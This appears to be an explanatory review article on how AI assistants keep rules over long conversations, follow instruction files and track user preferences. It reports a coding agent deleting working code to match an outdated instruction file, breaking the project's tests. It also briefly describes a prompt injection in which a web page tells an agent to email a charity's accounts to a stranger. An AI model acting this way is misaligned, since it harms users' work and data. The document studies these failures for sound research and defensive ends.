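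Gamage attributes the difference to attention dilution and to the traces that rules leave in the transcript. After ten replies that begin with "STATUS:", the model can follow the rule by copying the pattern. A reply that obeys a ban on bullet points shows no sign of the ban, so the model has to rely on the policy file, which is further back with each turn.

This explains why "STATUS:" and the incident number lasted, but it doesn't fit the rest of the table well. The ban on "however" hardly ever failed, though obeying it leaves no trace either. Qwen 3.5 often left out "[AUDIT-OK]", which leaves as clear a trace as "STATUS:". In EvolIF, forbidden words were the easiest of 12 groups of rules, with 88.9% compliance on average, and using a keyword an exact number of times was the hardest, at 35.6%. These averages cover whole conversations, so they don't measure decline, but they are evidence against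 the idea that models are generally worse at following prohibitions.

A simpler explanation is that the failed bans go against models' strong habits. Models tend to use bullet points in technical reports and code blocks when they discuss software, but they can easily avoid the word "however". Mistral was already breaking the bullet-point ban in about a quarter of its trials at turn 5, before much text had accumulated. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, for instance by measuring how often a model does each forbidden thing when no rule applies and checking whether that rate predicts which bans fail.

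Gamage tested dilution by adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, to the context window. At turn 5, this cut compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% in Mistral Large 3 and from 60% to 10% in Qwen 3.5. By turn 25, it made almost no difference, perhaps because compliance was already low without the added text.

Gamage also tested neutral filler, slightly longer than the tool descriptions, on two other models. The tool descriptions raised the overall failure rate by 12.7 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 points in Llama 3.3 70B. The filler reproduced 38% of that effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama. If attention scores were equal, the filler would have raised the failure rate at least as much as the tool descriptions did. The effects are small, but they suggest that the content of the added text matters as well as its length.

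### Imitation and conflicting requests

The assistant's own replies may speed up a decline. Once a bullet list slips into Mistral's reply at turn 10, it remains in the context window at turn 16 as an example to copy. Gamage acknowledges that this may inflate the failure rates, and suggests repeating the test with a history in which every earlier reply obeys the rules. For the officer, using "center" on page 31 would make it more likely to appear again on page 32.

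Ye and colleagues ran a related test on 17 models. Each model answered the final question after a history with its own replies, after the same kind of history with GPT-5.5's replies, and after the user's messages alone. These are the average scores, with partial credit:

| Earlier replies in the history | Remembering a passing remark | Using the latest values |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 44.3 | 61.3 |
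| GPT-5.5's | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| None | 41.2 | 75.1 |

In the tasks behind the first column, a user might mention cat hair on the couch at turn 2, then ask for flower recommendations at turn 45 and name lilies, which are poisonous to cats. GPT-5.5's replies helped because they tended to turn the remark into an explicit condition, such as keeping plants safe for pets. In the tasks behind the second column, prices or dates change repeatedly, and a model's own summaries retain old values that interfere with the new ones. Earlier replies can therefore make a rule easier or harder to follow, depending on what they contain. The experiment used one run and one judging model, so small differences, such as 44.3 versus 41.2, mean little.

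A later request can also conflict with a standing instruction. The officer might ask for a page aimed at American donors, then find American spelling in the next chapter too. *IHDec* (2026) examines conversations in which users ask for things that conflict with the system prompt. Models complied with the system prompt more often when their earlier replies were replaced with a neutral "I understand", and more often still when the replacements were written as if the user had never made the conflicting requests. In such conversations, some of what looks like forgetting is the model repeating its earlier departures from the system prompt.

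Conflict can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell in SEQUOR's single-rule conversations, where the user never changed the rule. But a request can make a rule harder to follow without contradicting it. For example, Gamage's final message is a request for a detailed incident report, which models tend to fill with bullet points.

### Reminders and other remedies

Repeating a rule is the best-supported way to keep it in force. Li, Liu and colleagues found that repeating the system prompt worked particularly well late in the conversation. In SEQUOR, models followed a new rule stated at turn 41 about as well as one stated at turn 1. This supports repetition only indirectly, because the test introduced new rules and didn't repeat old ones. If a repeated rule behaves like a new one, reminders should probably come more often as the conversation goes on, because compliance declined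 faster after each replacement of a rule.

In the 2024 experiments, heavier repetition of instructions lowered the model's exam scores, and long system prompts took up much of the context window. A short reminder takes up far less space. A 40-token note before each of 200 turns adds 8,000 tokens, less than 1% of a 1-million-token window.

The officer can type the reminder, or the product can insert it automatically, as the researchers did in 2024. Automatic reminders don't depend on the officer noticing a mistake. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, but reports no test of this. Those intervals are also lenient, because by then the model already breaks the bullet-point rule half the time. Failures in the study correlated with the number of tokens, not the number of turns, so reminders are better timed by the amount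 of text. If the assistant has just read three long spreadsheets, the officer should repeat the spelling rule before asking for the next chapter, even if only two turns have passed.

Automatically giving an assistant a correct list of its current rules doesn't completely solve the problem. *StateWise* (2026) compares a model trained to keep its own list with a system that receives a perfect one. The system with the perfect list went back to breaking its rules more often than the trained model did.

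The evidence for rewording a ban as a positive instruction is much weaker. Gamage's explanation suggests it should help, because following "use numbered lists" leaves something in the transcript to copy, whereas following "never use bullet points" doesn't. But the rule that failed most often in the policy file already combined the two: "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points". The ban on the first person also came with an alternative, "this agent", and that rule held. None of these studies compared the same rule in both wordings. Rewording takes no real effort, so it may be worth trying, but the officer shouldn't expect much from it.

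The officer could instead ask the assistant to begin each reply with a line that states the rules in force. This turns a ban into a required action that the officer can see, and it resembles what GPT-5.5's replies did for the passing remarks. But the line would not prove that the assistant had followed the rules. At turn 13, Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in every report and still used forbidden bullet points in 63% of them.

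A setting that lets the model reason before it answers also helps. In the tasks with passing remarks, it raised Kimi K2.6's score from 35.3% to 56.3% and that of Tencent's Hy3 from 36.4% to 55.4%. Explaining the task in a system prompt had mixed results when Jia and colleagues tried it on 50 conversations. The average share of fully correct turns rose from 52% to 61% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 43% to 46% for DeepSeek V3.2, but fell from 38% to 36% for Llama 4.

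Because a model may copy its own mistakes, the officer should also correct "center" in the draft and, if the product allows it, regenerate the faulty reply so that it drops out of the history. A more drastic option is to remove all the assistant's earlier replies except the draft of the annual report. This may harm later answers less than one would expect. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examines real conversations and finds that models often answered about as well without their earlier replies as with them.

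Rules that a program can check need no reminder. Simple text matching was enough to score all eight of Gamage's rules, and a spelling checker set to British English will catch most American spellings, whatever caused them. No such check exists for putting the summary before the detail, so the officer should save reminders for rules like this and read the opening of each new chapter.

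## Instruction files and a project's existing conventions

Nobody has told the officer's assistant how the charity labels its tables. It can learn this by opening an earlier annual report and copying the format it finds there, or by reading a rule in an instruction file, such as "Number tables by chapter and put the title above the table". The example and the rule may contain the same information, but agents treat them very differently.

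Nearly all the research on instruction files comes from software, where developers keep a project's files and their history in a repository. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covers 22,854 popular, active repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median project had 818 words of instructions. On average, about half of the statements were rules, 30% described the project, and the rest were references such as commands and pointers to other files.

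### Why a written rule outranks the code

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, trace how instruction files and existing code reach the model. Claude Code sends the instruction file as a user message, introduced with the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, also sends the file in a user message and labels it as instructions. Existing code has no such label, and it reaches the model as tool output only after the agent opens the relevant file.

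Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output. This protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a web page or document that an agent will read. If the officer's assistant opens a supplier's website and finds a hidden instruction to email the charity's accounts to a stranger, it should treat the instruction as part of the page's content and not follow it.

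The ranking causes trouble when a rule is only a description. For example, "Use print() for progress messages" looks like a command, but it may only record how the code worked when someone wrote the line. If the team later switches from print() to logging, the outdated line still ranks as an instruction, above the current code, which ranks as tool output.

Outdated lines are fairly common in instruction files. Xu and Wu cite a check of 356 public repositories, 23.0% of which had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. They also found that for 13 days after Supabase, a large software project, moved its dashboard to version 19 of a web framework, one of its instruction files still listed version 18. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of popular open-source projects with instruction files had edited them after adding them. Company projects may update theirs less often, since Xu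 and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the files had never changed.

### When the file and the code disagree

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written standard and working code that contradicted it. For instance, the standard might require storing money as whole cents while the code used fractions. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every contested decision. They also did so when the researchers swapped the two, so that the standard required the worse practice and the code showed the better one. The agents were therefore not just choosing the better practice.

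The researchers then ran ten trials each with a correct standard, no standard and an outdated one. Agents wrote the better form 100% of the time with the correct standard, 33% with no standard and only the code to go by, and 0% with the outdated standard, which was therefore worse than having none. The 33% result suggests that the officer shouldn't rely on the assistant to pick up the table labels from old reports, even if it opens them.

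Xu and Wu studied the same conflict in 40 small Python projects whose instruction files required one set of conventions while the existing code consistently used another. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, had to add a feature to each project that involved four or five choices between the two sets of conventions. Each agent did each task twice with the project unchanged and twice with a sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects, for a total of 320 runs.

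Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. The sentence told the agent that if documentation and code disagree, it should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and point out each inconsistency in its final reply. With it, 91.4% of the choices followed the code. The table shows the results for each agent, first without the sentence and then with it:

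| Result | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% → 94.4% | 0.8% → 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 → 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 → 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 → 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 → 0 of 80 |

Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time and still followed the file. In one reply, it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md". Codex CLI sometimes changed working code to match the file. In the 20 runs where it did this, it removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17. But Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money and how to handle configuration.

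Xu and Wu attribute these results to instructions ranking above tool output. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it directly, because telling agents clearly which source to follow would probably work whatever the reason for their original preference. Agents might also prefer the file because a written rule is more explicit than a pattern inferred from examples, or because they read the file first. Mohammadi and colleagues left these possibilities open. An experiment could separate them by putting the same written rule in an ordinary file that the agent has to open with a tool.

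The added sentence is right only if the code is more up to date than the file, which was true of all 40 projects by design. While a team is moving to a new convention, the file is often more up to date, because the team may put the new rule there first, when most of the code still follows the old one. An agent given the sentence would keep adding code in the old style. The sentence would also be wrong for old code that the team knows to be unsafe.

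The officer could run into this too if the charity decides to put table titles below the tables from this year on. Every earlier report would then contradict the new rule, and the sentence would be an instruction to follow them. The officer should then leave the sentence out, or state in the project's file that the old reports are no longer a model for table titles. Xu and Wu didn't test whether such a note would override the sentence. The request to report inconsistencies is useful either way, because it brings the conflict to someone who knows which source is current.

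### How reliably agents follow the file

In these experiments, the agent had to pick one convention or the other anyway. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a rule that requires something extra. The instruction file told Claude Code to start every function (a named block of code that does one job) it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The comment is easy to detect, and it never appeared in the 1,669 functions that agents wrote without the file.

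Over 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied four features of the files that people often worry about. None had a detectable effect:

| What varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length, from 25 to 500 lines | 60.0% to 67.7% |
| Position of the rule, from top to bottom | 61.8% to 67.7% |
| One file, two files or four | 61.7% to 68.2% |
| A contradicting rule in a second file, absent or present | 63.7% and 64.1% |

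The evidence is stronger for length and contradiction than for the other two, where the study could rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points. The study also can't show whether attention dilution matters in long work, because even 500 lines take up a small part of a modern context window.

Compliance did change as the agent wrote more code. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. If p is the probability that a function has the comment, the odds are p / (1 − p), and each further function multiplies them by 0.944. Suppose an agent starts with 95% compliance:

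- starting odds: 0.95 / 0.05 = 19
- odds after 15 more functions: 19 × 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 19 × 0.42 ≈ 8
- compliance after 15 more functions: 8 / (8 + 1) ≈ 89%

The agents in the study complied about 65% of the time on average, far less than 95%. With 65% as the starting rate, the same calculation gives about 44%.

This steady decline is an average over quite different patterns. When the task was building an analytics dashboard, the odds fell by about 17% per function, but when it was adding a login system, there was no clear overall trend. Among sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, but the agent still added the comment to 55% of the functions after it, so it hadn't lost the rule permanently. Compliance also varied by file type. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% early in the session to 14% late, but it stayed high in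 page and layout files.

McMillan had not planned to test for the decline and noticed it while analysing the data, so it needs independent replication. Each session was also a single unattended request, not a long conversation. Adding a fixed comment is a trivial task, so it is a clean measure but a poor guide to how often an agent would follow a harder rule, such as putting the summary before the detail.

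*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents follow rules from real projects. The researchers had a model write a small checking program for each rule and ran the programs on changes that agents had made under those rules. Of 2,053 rules, agents followed 54.4% every time, 37.3% never, and 8.3% some of the time. Half of the rules had three or fewer relevant changes to check, which exaggerates the split, but it also appeared among rules with at least five. The percentages are rough because only 71.3% of the programs in a sample the researchers inspected tested the rule correctly. Many of the others were too strict, but the method also counted some irrelevant changes as compliant.

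A rule that an agent never follows may go against its habits. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports over 99% compliance with rules that match a model's usual coding patterns, and a gap of 9.3 percentage points for rules that conflict with them. This supports the idea that bans on bullet points fail because models tend to use them. But agents can follow rules that go against their habits. In the trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents followed a standard that required worse code than they would normally write.

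### Whether instruction files help at all

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) tested whether these files help agents solve programming tasks. Four agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real software problems, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents worked without a file, with a model-written file, or, on the new tasks, with the developers' file.

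Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three differences could easily be due to chance. The effect on cost was clearer. Model-written files raised it by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. McMillan says the study shows that files tend to reduce success, which is harsher than these results justify.

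The agents did use the instruction files. They ran uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also searched more files and ran more tests, which explains much of the extra cost. But overviews of the project, which agent makers recommend, didn't help them find the relevant files any sooner.

Other studies found different effects on time and token use. According to Voria and colleagues, Lulla and colleagues found that agents took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens in projects with an AGENTS.md file. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026), which Zarzycki cites, found that prohibitions helped agents, but also that random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones, so the content of the rules may not have caused the improvement.

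The ETH Zurich results are less relevant to conventions than they seem, because the researchers counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests, and most conventions don't affect whether it does. An instruction file that gets every table in the annual report labelled correctly would be worth having even if it made none of the figures more accurate.

### What to write down

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to specific instructions that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions, and leaving out the overview. The results from Mohammadi and colleagues suggest a slightly broader rule: a convention may be worth writing down even if the existing work already shows it, because agents copied it from code alone only a third of the time. For the annual report, the file could be very short:

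- Use British spelling.
- Start each chapter with the summary, then give the detail.
- Number tables by chapter ("Table 3.2") and put the title above the table.
- Take the budget figure from the latest accounts, not from earlier drafts.

The last line doesn't include the figure, so it stays correct when the finance team changes the budget. A pointer to the current source generally goes out of date less easily than a copy.

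Recording why a rule exists also helps. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of the instructions came with no reason, which makes it hard to tell later whether a rule is still needed. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, had AI agents maintain a set of instructions over 51 rounds of revision. When each rule had a structured comment recording the failure behind it, the likely cause and how well the rule had worked since, the instructions ended up 1.4% larger than necessary. Without comments, they were 211.3% larger than necessary and satisfied no more of the requirements. Free-form explanations gave almost none of this benefit. McMillan's results suggest that some extra length doesn't reduce compliance, but a person still has to read the whole file to find what is wrong in it.

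### What to enforce automatically

Software can enforce some rules without relying on the model. A linter is a program that checks files against fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden words. A hook is a script that the agent's software runs automatically at set points, such as before each command or after each edit. Either can stop a mistake even if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two agents with similar limits. The agent whose limits were built into the software never exceeded them, while the agent that had them only in its prompt often did, in one case taking 67 steps with a limit of 30. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) cites ContextCov, a system that turns written instructions into executable checks and raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

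Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also recorded 118 agent failures over six weeks in a personal repository. One recurring mistake was adding an item without updating the total elsewhere in the documentation. Without an automatic check, the agent made this mistake in all three test runs. With the check, the software rejected the agent's first attempt and listed the numbers that were wrong, and the agent corrected them in both runs that it completed.

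Checks can also go wrong. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's hooks blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and it missed a dangerous command written in a slightly different form. Not every rule is suitable for a check, either. Voria and colleagues started with 6,552 rules that seemed checkable and got a usable program for 62.9% of them, and some of those programs were wrong. In the annual report, a script could probably check the table numbers as well as the spelling.

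### Keeping the file current

The best time to update the file is in the same piece of work that changes the convention. People forget to do this, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether an AI agent could find outdated statements by comparing the documentation with the rest of the project. A single audit with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known errors, and three audits together found 64%. Nearly everything the audits flagged was a real error, so the findings were worth acting on, but an audit that found nothing would not have shown that the documentation was up to date. The audits did best when two current files contradicted each other, and did poorly when only the project's history revealed the error.

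Rules can also remain in place after the problem they were meant to solve has gone. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated old failures with a newer model, with and without the fixes made for them. One fix was a written rule to check the latest log entry before quoting a decision, and the newer model did this in all three runs without the rule. Three runs are too few to justify deleting the rule, but all 30 runs in the study took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a team could afford to repeat such a test many more times whenever it changes models.

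## Following preferences that users state, imply or outgrow

An instruction file can hold the rule "start each chapter with the summary" only after someone has stated the preference. In week one, the officer instead moved the summary to the top of two drafts and left the assistant to infer the rule. By week three, the officer had come to like opening with a short story, but hadn't mentioned that either.

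Following a preference can mean recalling what the user said, inferring a preference the user implied, or noticing that a preference has changed. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

### Recalling a stated preference

Suppose a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans. An ordinary answer will include jazz clubs. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a test built from 1,000 such preference-question pairs. Each preference appears in three forms, one stated and two implied, and unrelated turns from real chatbot logs separate it from the question.

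With ten turns in between, or about 3,000 tokens, most models followed a stated preference in fewer than 10% of their answers. These were models from 2024, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. The sorting of errors has aged better. In the jazz example, the four types look like this:

- Unaware: the assistant recommends a jazz club and doesn't mention the preference.
- Hallucinated: it credits the user with some other preference and recommends the jazz club.
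- Inconsistent: it acknowledges that the user dislikes jazz and recommends the jazz club anyway.
- Unhelpful: it gives no useful recommendation, often because it can't recall the preference.

Without a reminder, most errors were of the unaware type, and adding one sentence telling the model to consider the user's preferences removed many of them. On restaurant questions, the reminder raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview from 50% to 98% after ten turns and from 14% to 98% after 300 turns, so that model could find the preference but often didn't use it without the reminder. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 7% to 91% after ten turns, but after 300 turns it scored 9% without the reminder and 5% with it, probably because it could no longer find the preference. By pushing models to personalise, reminders also led them to invent preferences more often or decline to answer.

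When a user stated one preference and later its opposite, models followed the later one more often than when the two preferences were on unrelated topics. Zhao and colleagues suspect that extra talk about preferences draws the model's attention to them.

### Inferring an unstated preference

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested how much the wording matters. Their test, RealPref, has 100 invented users with ten preferences each, plus three more per user that follow from the reasons behind the first ten, for 1,300 in all. Users express each of the original ten in four ways, from the most explicit to the least:

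| How the user expresses it | Example: prefers dancing to the gym |
|---|---|
| Direct statement | Says so in one turn |
| Mention in context | Says so while discussing something else |
| Style | Wonders aloud how anyone can face a treadmill every day |
| Experience | Tries the gym, gives up, then reports enjoying a dance class, over several sessions |

The officer's two edits are closest to the last row. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, scores fell significantly from the first row to the second and again to the third, but did not clearly differ between the last two rows. Two of the other models, Llama 3.3 70B and a large Qwen3 model, showed no significant trend, perhaps because they seldom used preferences in free-form answers, no matter how the user had expressed those preferences.

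Longer histories also lowered GPT-5's scores, which dropped at every step from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. They dropped further when the total stayed at 142,000 but more of the unrelated conversation came after the preference.

The implied preferences were clear enough to work out. People who read only the relevant conversations picked the right answer out of four at least 96% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 56% without reading any conversation, often by choosing the odd one out. Guo and colleagues therefore added true-or-false questions, on which guessing without the conversations gave 55%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 95% of these correctly when it read only the sessions that revealed a preference through experience. When such preferences were part of a 37,000-token history, GPT-5 mini got about 82% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 68%. The comparison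 is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that finding and using the evidence is harder than interpreting it.

Models did even worse on preferences that users never expressed in any form. For instance, someone who buys only cruelty-free cosmetics and likes hiking might also want natural cleaning products. It is debatable whether an assistant should make such inferences unasked, since it has to guess at a reason that connects the person's preferences.

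Many preferences also hold only in certain situations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who wants classical methods emphasised in a paper written with one colleague and computational methods in a paper written with another. The officer's wish for an appendix with no summary is another such preference. The test contains 756 histories. In each, a simulated user reveals situational preferences through feedback over eight sessions and then makes a new request, and the model must identify which preference applies.

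To score the answer, the researchers split the true preference and the model's version into short checklists and compare them, with half credit for partial matches:

- precision = the share of the model's items that match the true preference
- recall = the share of the true items that the model's version covers

Of the ten models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at identifying users' preferences, with 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. About half of the preferences it attributed to the user were wrong or irrelevant to the request. When it saw only the sessions that shared the current preference, its precision rose to 69.6% and its recall to 84.5%. When the researchers gave the models the correct preference, almost all of them wrote answers that satisfied it, so most of the difficulty was in identifying which earlier sessions applied. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% used a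 preference from the wrong situation.

Eight of the ten models Kim and colleagues tested scored highest when a user's preference had reversed partway through the history, which the researchers had expected to be the hardest case. This seems to be because models favour recent sessions, which contain the current preference after a reversal. The two exceptions were the best models overall. Favouring recent sessions can't help when a user's preference has changed but they haven't said so.

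### When the user changes without saying so

*HorizonBench* tests this last case. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) released it in April and revised it in November. Real chat logs don't record when or why someone's preferences changed, so a program first sets a simulated user's preferences at each point over six months, and a language model then writes conversations to match. Some life events change two to five related preferences at once. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences, although later conversations may reveal them.

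The histories of 360 simulated users average about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. Each question gives the model a history and five possible replies to the user's latest message. One reply fits what the user wants now. If the preference has changed, another fits what the user wanted before.

One of these users, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she asks the assistant to listen and not lecture. She responds warmly to images such as artisans restoring a mural, which shows that she likes emotional support in the form of stories. In October the restaurant has a fire and the community helps rebuild it, and in November she wins a national heritage award. By then, according to the program's records, she prefers a step-by-step plan.

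On 4 December she is preparing for a radio debate about a plan to rezone her block. She is still nervous and asks for a "confidence jolt". The five replies are:

- A: a story in which she walks through the old city at dawn and recalls an earlier success
- B: three steps for the next day, with an opening line, an example from Boston and a closing compromise
- C: a series of questions for her to reflect on
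- D: quick tips, such as keeping her shoulders back and water nearby
- E: sympathy and an invitation to breathe together

B is correct, and A is outdated. A model that uses only the September conversation will pick A. To pick B, it has to connect the later events with how she now likes to be supported. The answers to such questions can be debatable, since D also suits a request for a quick confidence boost rather well.

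The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% that random guessing would give, because the researchers kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the history. This left 4,245 of 45,006 candidates. In these questions, the reply that models would generally pick without the history is nearly always wrong. The scores therefore don't show how often assistants misjudge their users in ordinary conversations.

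On average, models chose the outdated reply in 29.2% of their errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. The share was above 25% for every model. All 25 models were also less accurate when the preference had changed, averaging 25.1% correct, compared with 27.9% when it hadn't.

These effects are small. The average model gets about 75 of 100 questions about changed preferences wrong. It picks the outdated reply in 22 of those, compared with 19 if its errors were spread evenly. A bigger problem is that models often miss what the user wants even when it hasn't changed, as their low scores on unchanged preferences show.

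The average also depends on which model wrote the conversations. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of errors on questions written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half of the questions. So most of the excess comes from o3's questions, which make up less than a quarter of the total. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences varies less, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three.

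Other versions of the test give much larger effects. When the researchers relaxed the filter to keep questions that at least three of the five models had missed, average accuracy rose to 38.9%, and 54.3% of the errors were the outdated reply. When the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, that share was 47.7%. These versions used different sets of questions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. They do suggest that the strict filter doesn't cause the models' tendency to follow old preferences, though the size of that tendency varies a great deal with the test's design.

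### What one sentence can do

A separate experiment gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and gave them to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. First the models got the full history. Then they got only the conversations that mattered, typically about 5,300 tokens: those expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. In a third version, the user added one sentence to the conversation about the event, saying that a preference had changed and what it was now. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a note-taking version in the last row:

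| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

Cutting the history to the relevant 3% or so didn't help, so its length can't explain the models' failures. Adding a sentence that named the new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4. Both gains are clear even with margins of error of about eight points either way on 200 questions. A paraphrase that conveyed the preference without naming it worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching words.

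Without the sentence, GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated reply on 76 questions and Gemini 4 on 47, over half of each model's errors. Adding the sentence corrected 33 of the 76 and 27 of the 47. On at least those corrected questions, the models had the evidence available but still followed the earlier preference.

GPT-6 Astra still missed about half the questions after the user had spelled out the change. Unclear replies explain only part of this, since both models named the intended preference about 82% of the time when they read the replies one at a time. The failure looks more like the familiar gap between stating a requirement and acting on it. *STALE* (2026), a test with 400 scenarios in which later information implicitly invalidates an earlier memory, likewise found that models could recognise a memory as outdated and still not apply the update. They were also easily misled by questions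 worded as if the old information were still true. If the officer asks for "the usual opening" in week three, that wording alone may lead the assistant to bring the summary back.

People don't always agree on the right answer either. For 60 questions, three annotators read the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then chose the new preference from five options. A majority picked the intended option on 86.7% of the questions, and all three picked it on 70%. Their task was much easier than the models', since they didn't have to find the event or suspect that it mattered, and seeing it next to the old preference hinted that something had changed.

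Disagreement among annotators doesn't explain the models' errors, though. On the 42 questions where all three annotators chose the intended answer, the original 25 models scored 29.9%, little better than on the full test, and in 29.8% of their errors they chose the outdated reply. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% and Gemini 4 scored 76.2%.

### Why search and notes don't find the change

Products often search a long history for passages that resemble the current question and give the model only those. Li and colleagues tried four ways of selecting ten turns from the history. One matched words, two matched meaning, and one took the most recent turns. All four lowered accuracy for all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% with the full history to between 40.3% and 42.8%.

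The word-matching search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A question about confidence before a debate has few words in common with a conversation about a heritage award. For the officer, the relevant remark might be that a donor wrote in to say how much one family's story had moved her, which a search for "how to open chapter 6" would not find.

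Models did no better with notes than with the conversations themselves. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with notes from Mem0, a program that writes them as conversations arrive, and 19.3% with the full history. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 were told to write their own notes from the relevant conversations and to record any preference that had changed and why. With these notes, they scored 5.5 and 16 points lower, respectively, than when they read the conversations directly.

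Notes were more useful in RealPref. In a small test of preferences revealed through experience, awareness of the preference scored 4.3 out of 5 with Mem0's notes and 3.7 with a search. The user's remarks in that test were about the preference itself, and the notes could collect them in one place. When a user mentions a life event, the remark isn't directly about the preference, so the program writing the notes has to infer the change at that moment or the notes will keep the old preference.

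### How often people's preferences really change

To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys, about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, such as those about food, risk and work style. In each survey they also named something new they expected to do in the next two weeks, and rated six preferences it might change. At the next survey they said whether they had done it and rated the six again. The released data contain 83,024 ratings.

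The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5% of the 470 events that took place and had complete ratings changed preferences, and the ratings that crossed the threshold moved by 3.64 points on average. The researchers therefore gave each simulated life event a 15% chance of changing preferences.

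The result depends heavily on the threshold. At two points, 45.7% of events count, and at four points only 6.6% do. Ratings also vary between surveys when nothing has happened, so the 17.5% may include some of that variation. Planned experiences differ from events like a fire or a divorce, so the result may not apply to those. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so other people may change more or less than they did.

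Even so, by the researchers' own measure, more than four out of five events in the study left people's preferences more or less unchanged. An assistant that revised its picture of the user after every promotion or house move would usually be wrong. *HorizonBench* measures the opposite error, keeping an old preference too long, and an assistant that avoided this error by updating too readily would be no better.

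### When to infer and when to ask

If the evidence is ambiguous, the assistant can act on its best guess or ask the user. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compare the expected value of each option. The assistant estimates how good the result will be if it acts now and how good it will be if it first hears the user's answer. It then subtracts the burden each option puts on the user, such as reading a question or correcting a mistake, and asks only if asking has the higher expected value.

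In a simple case where the answer would settle the matter, this means asking when

probability that the best guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question.

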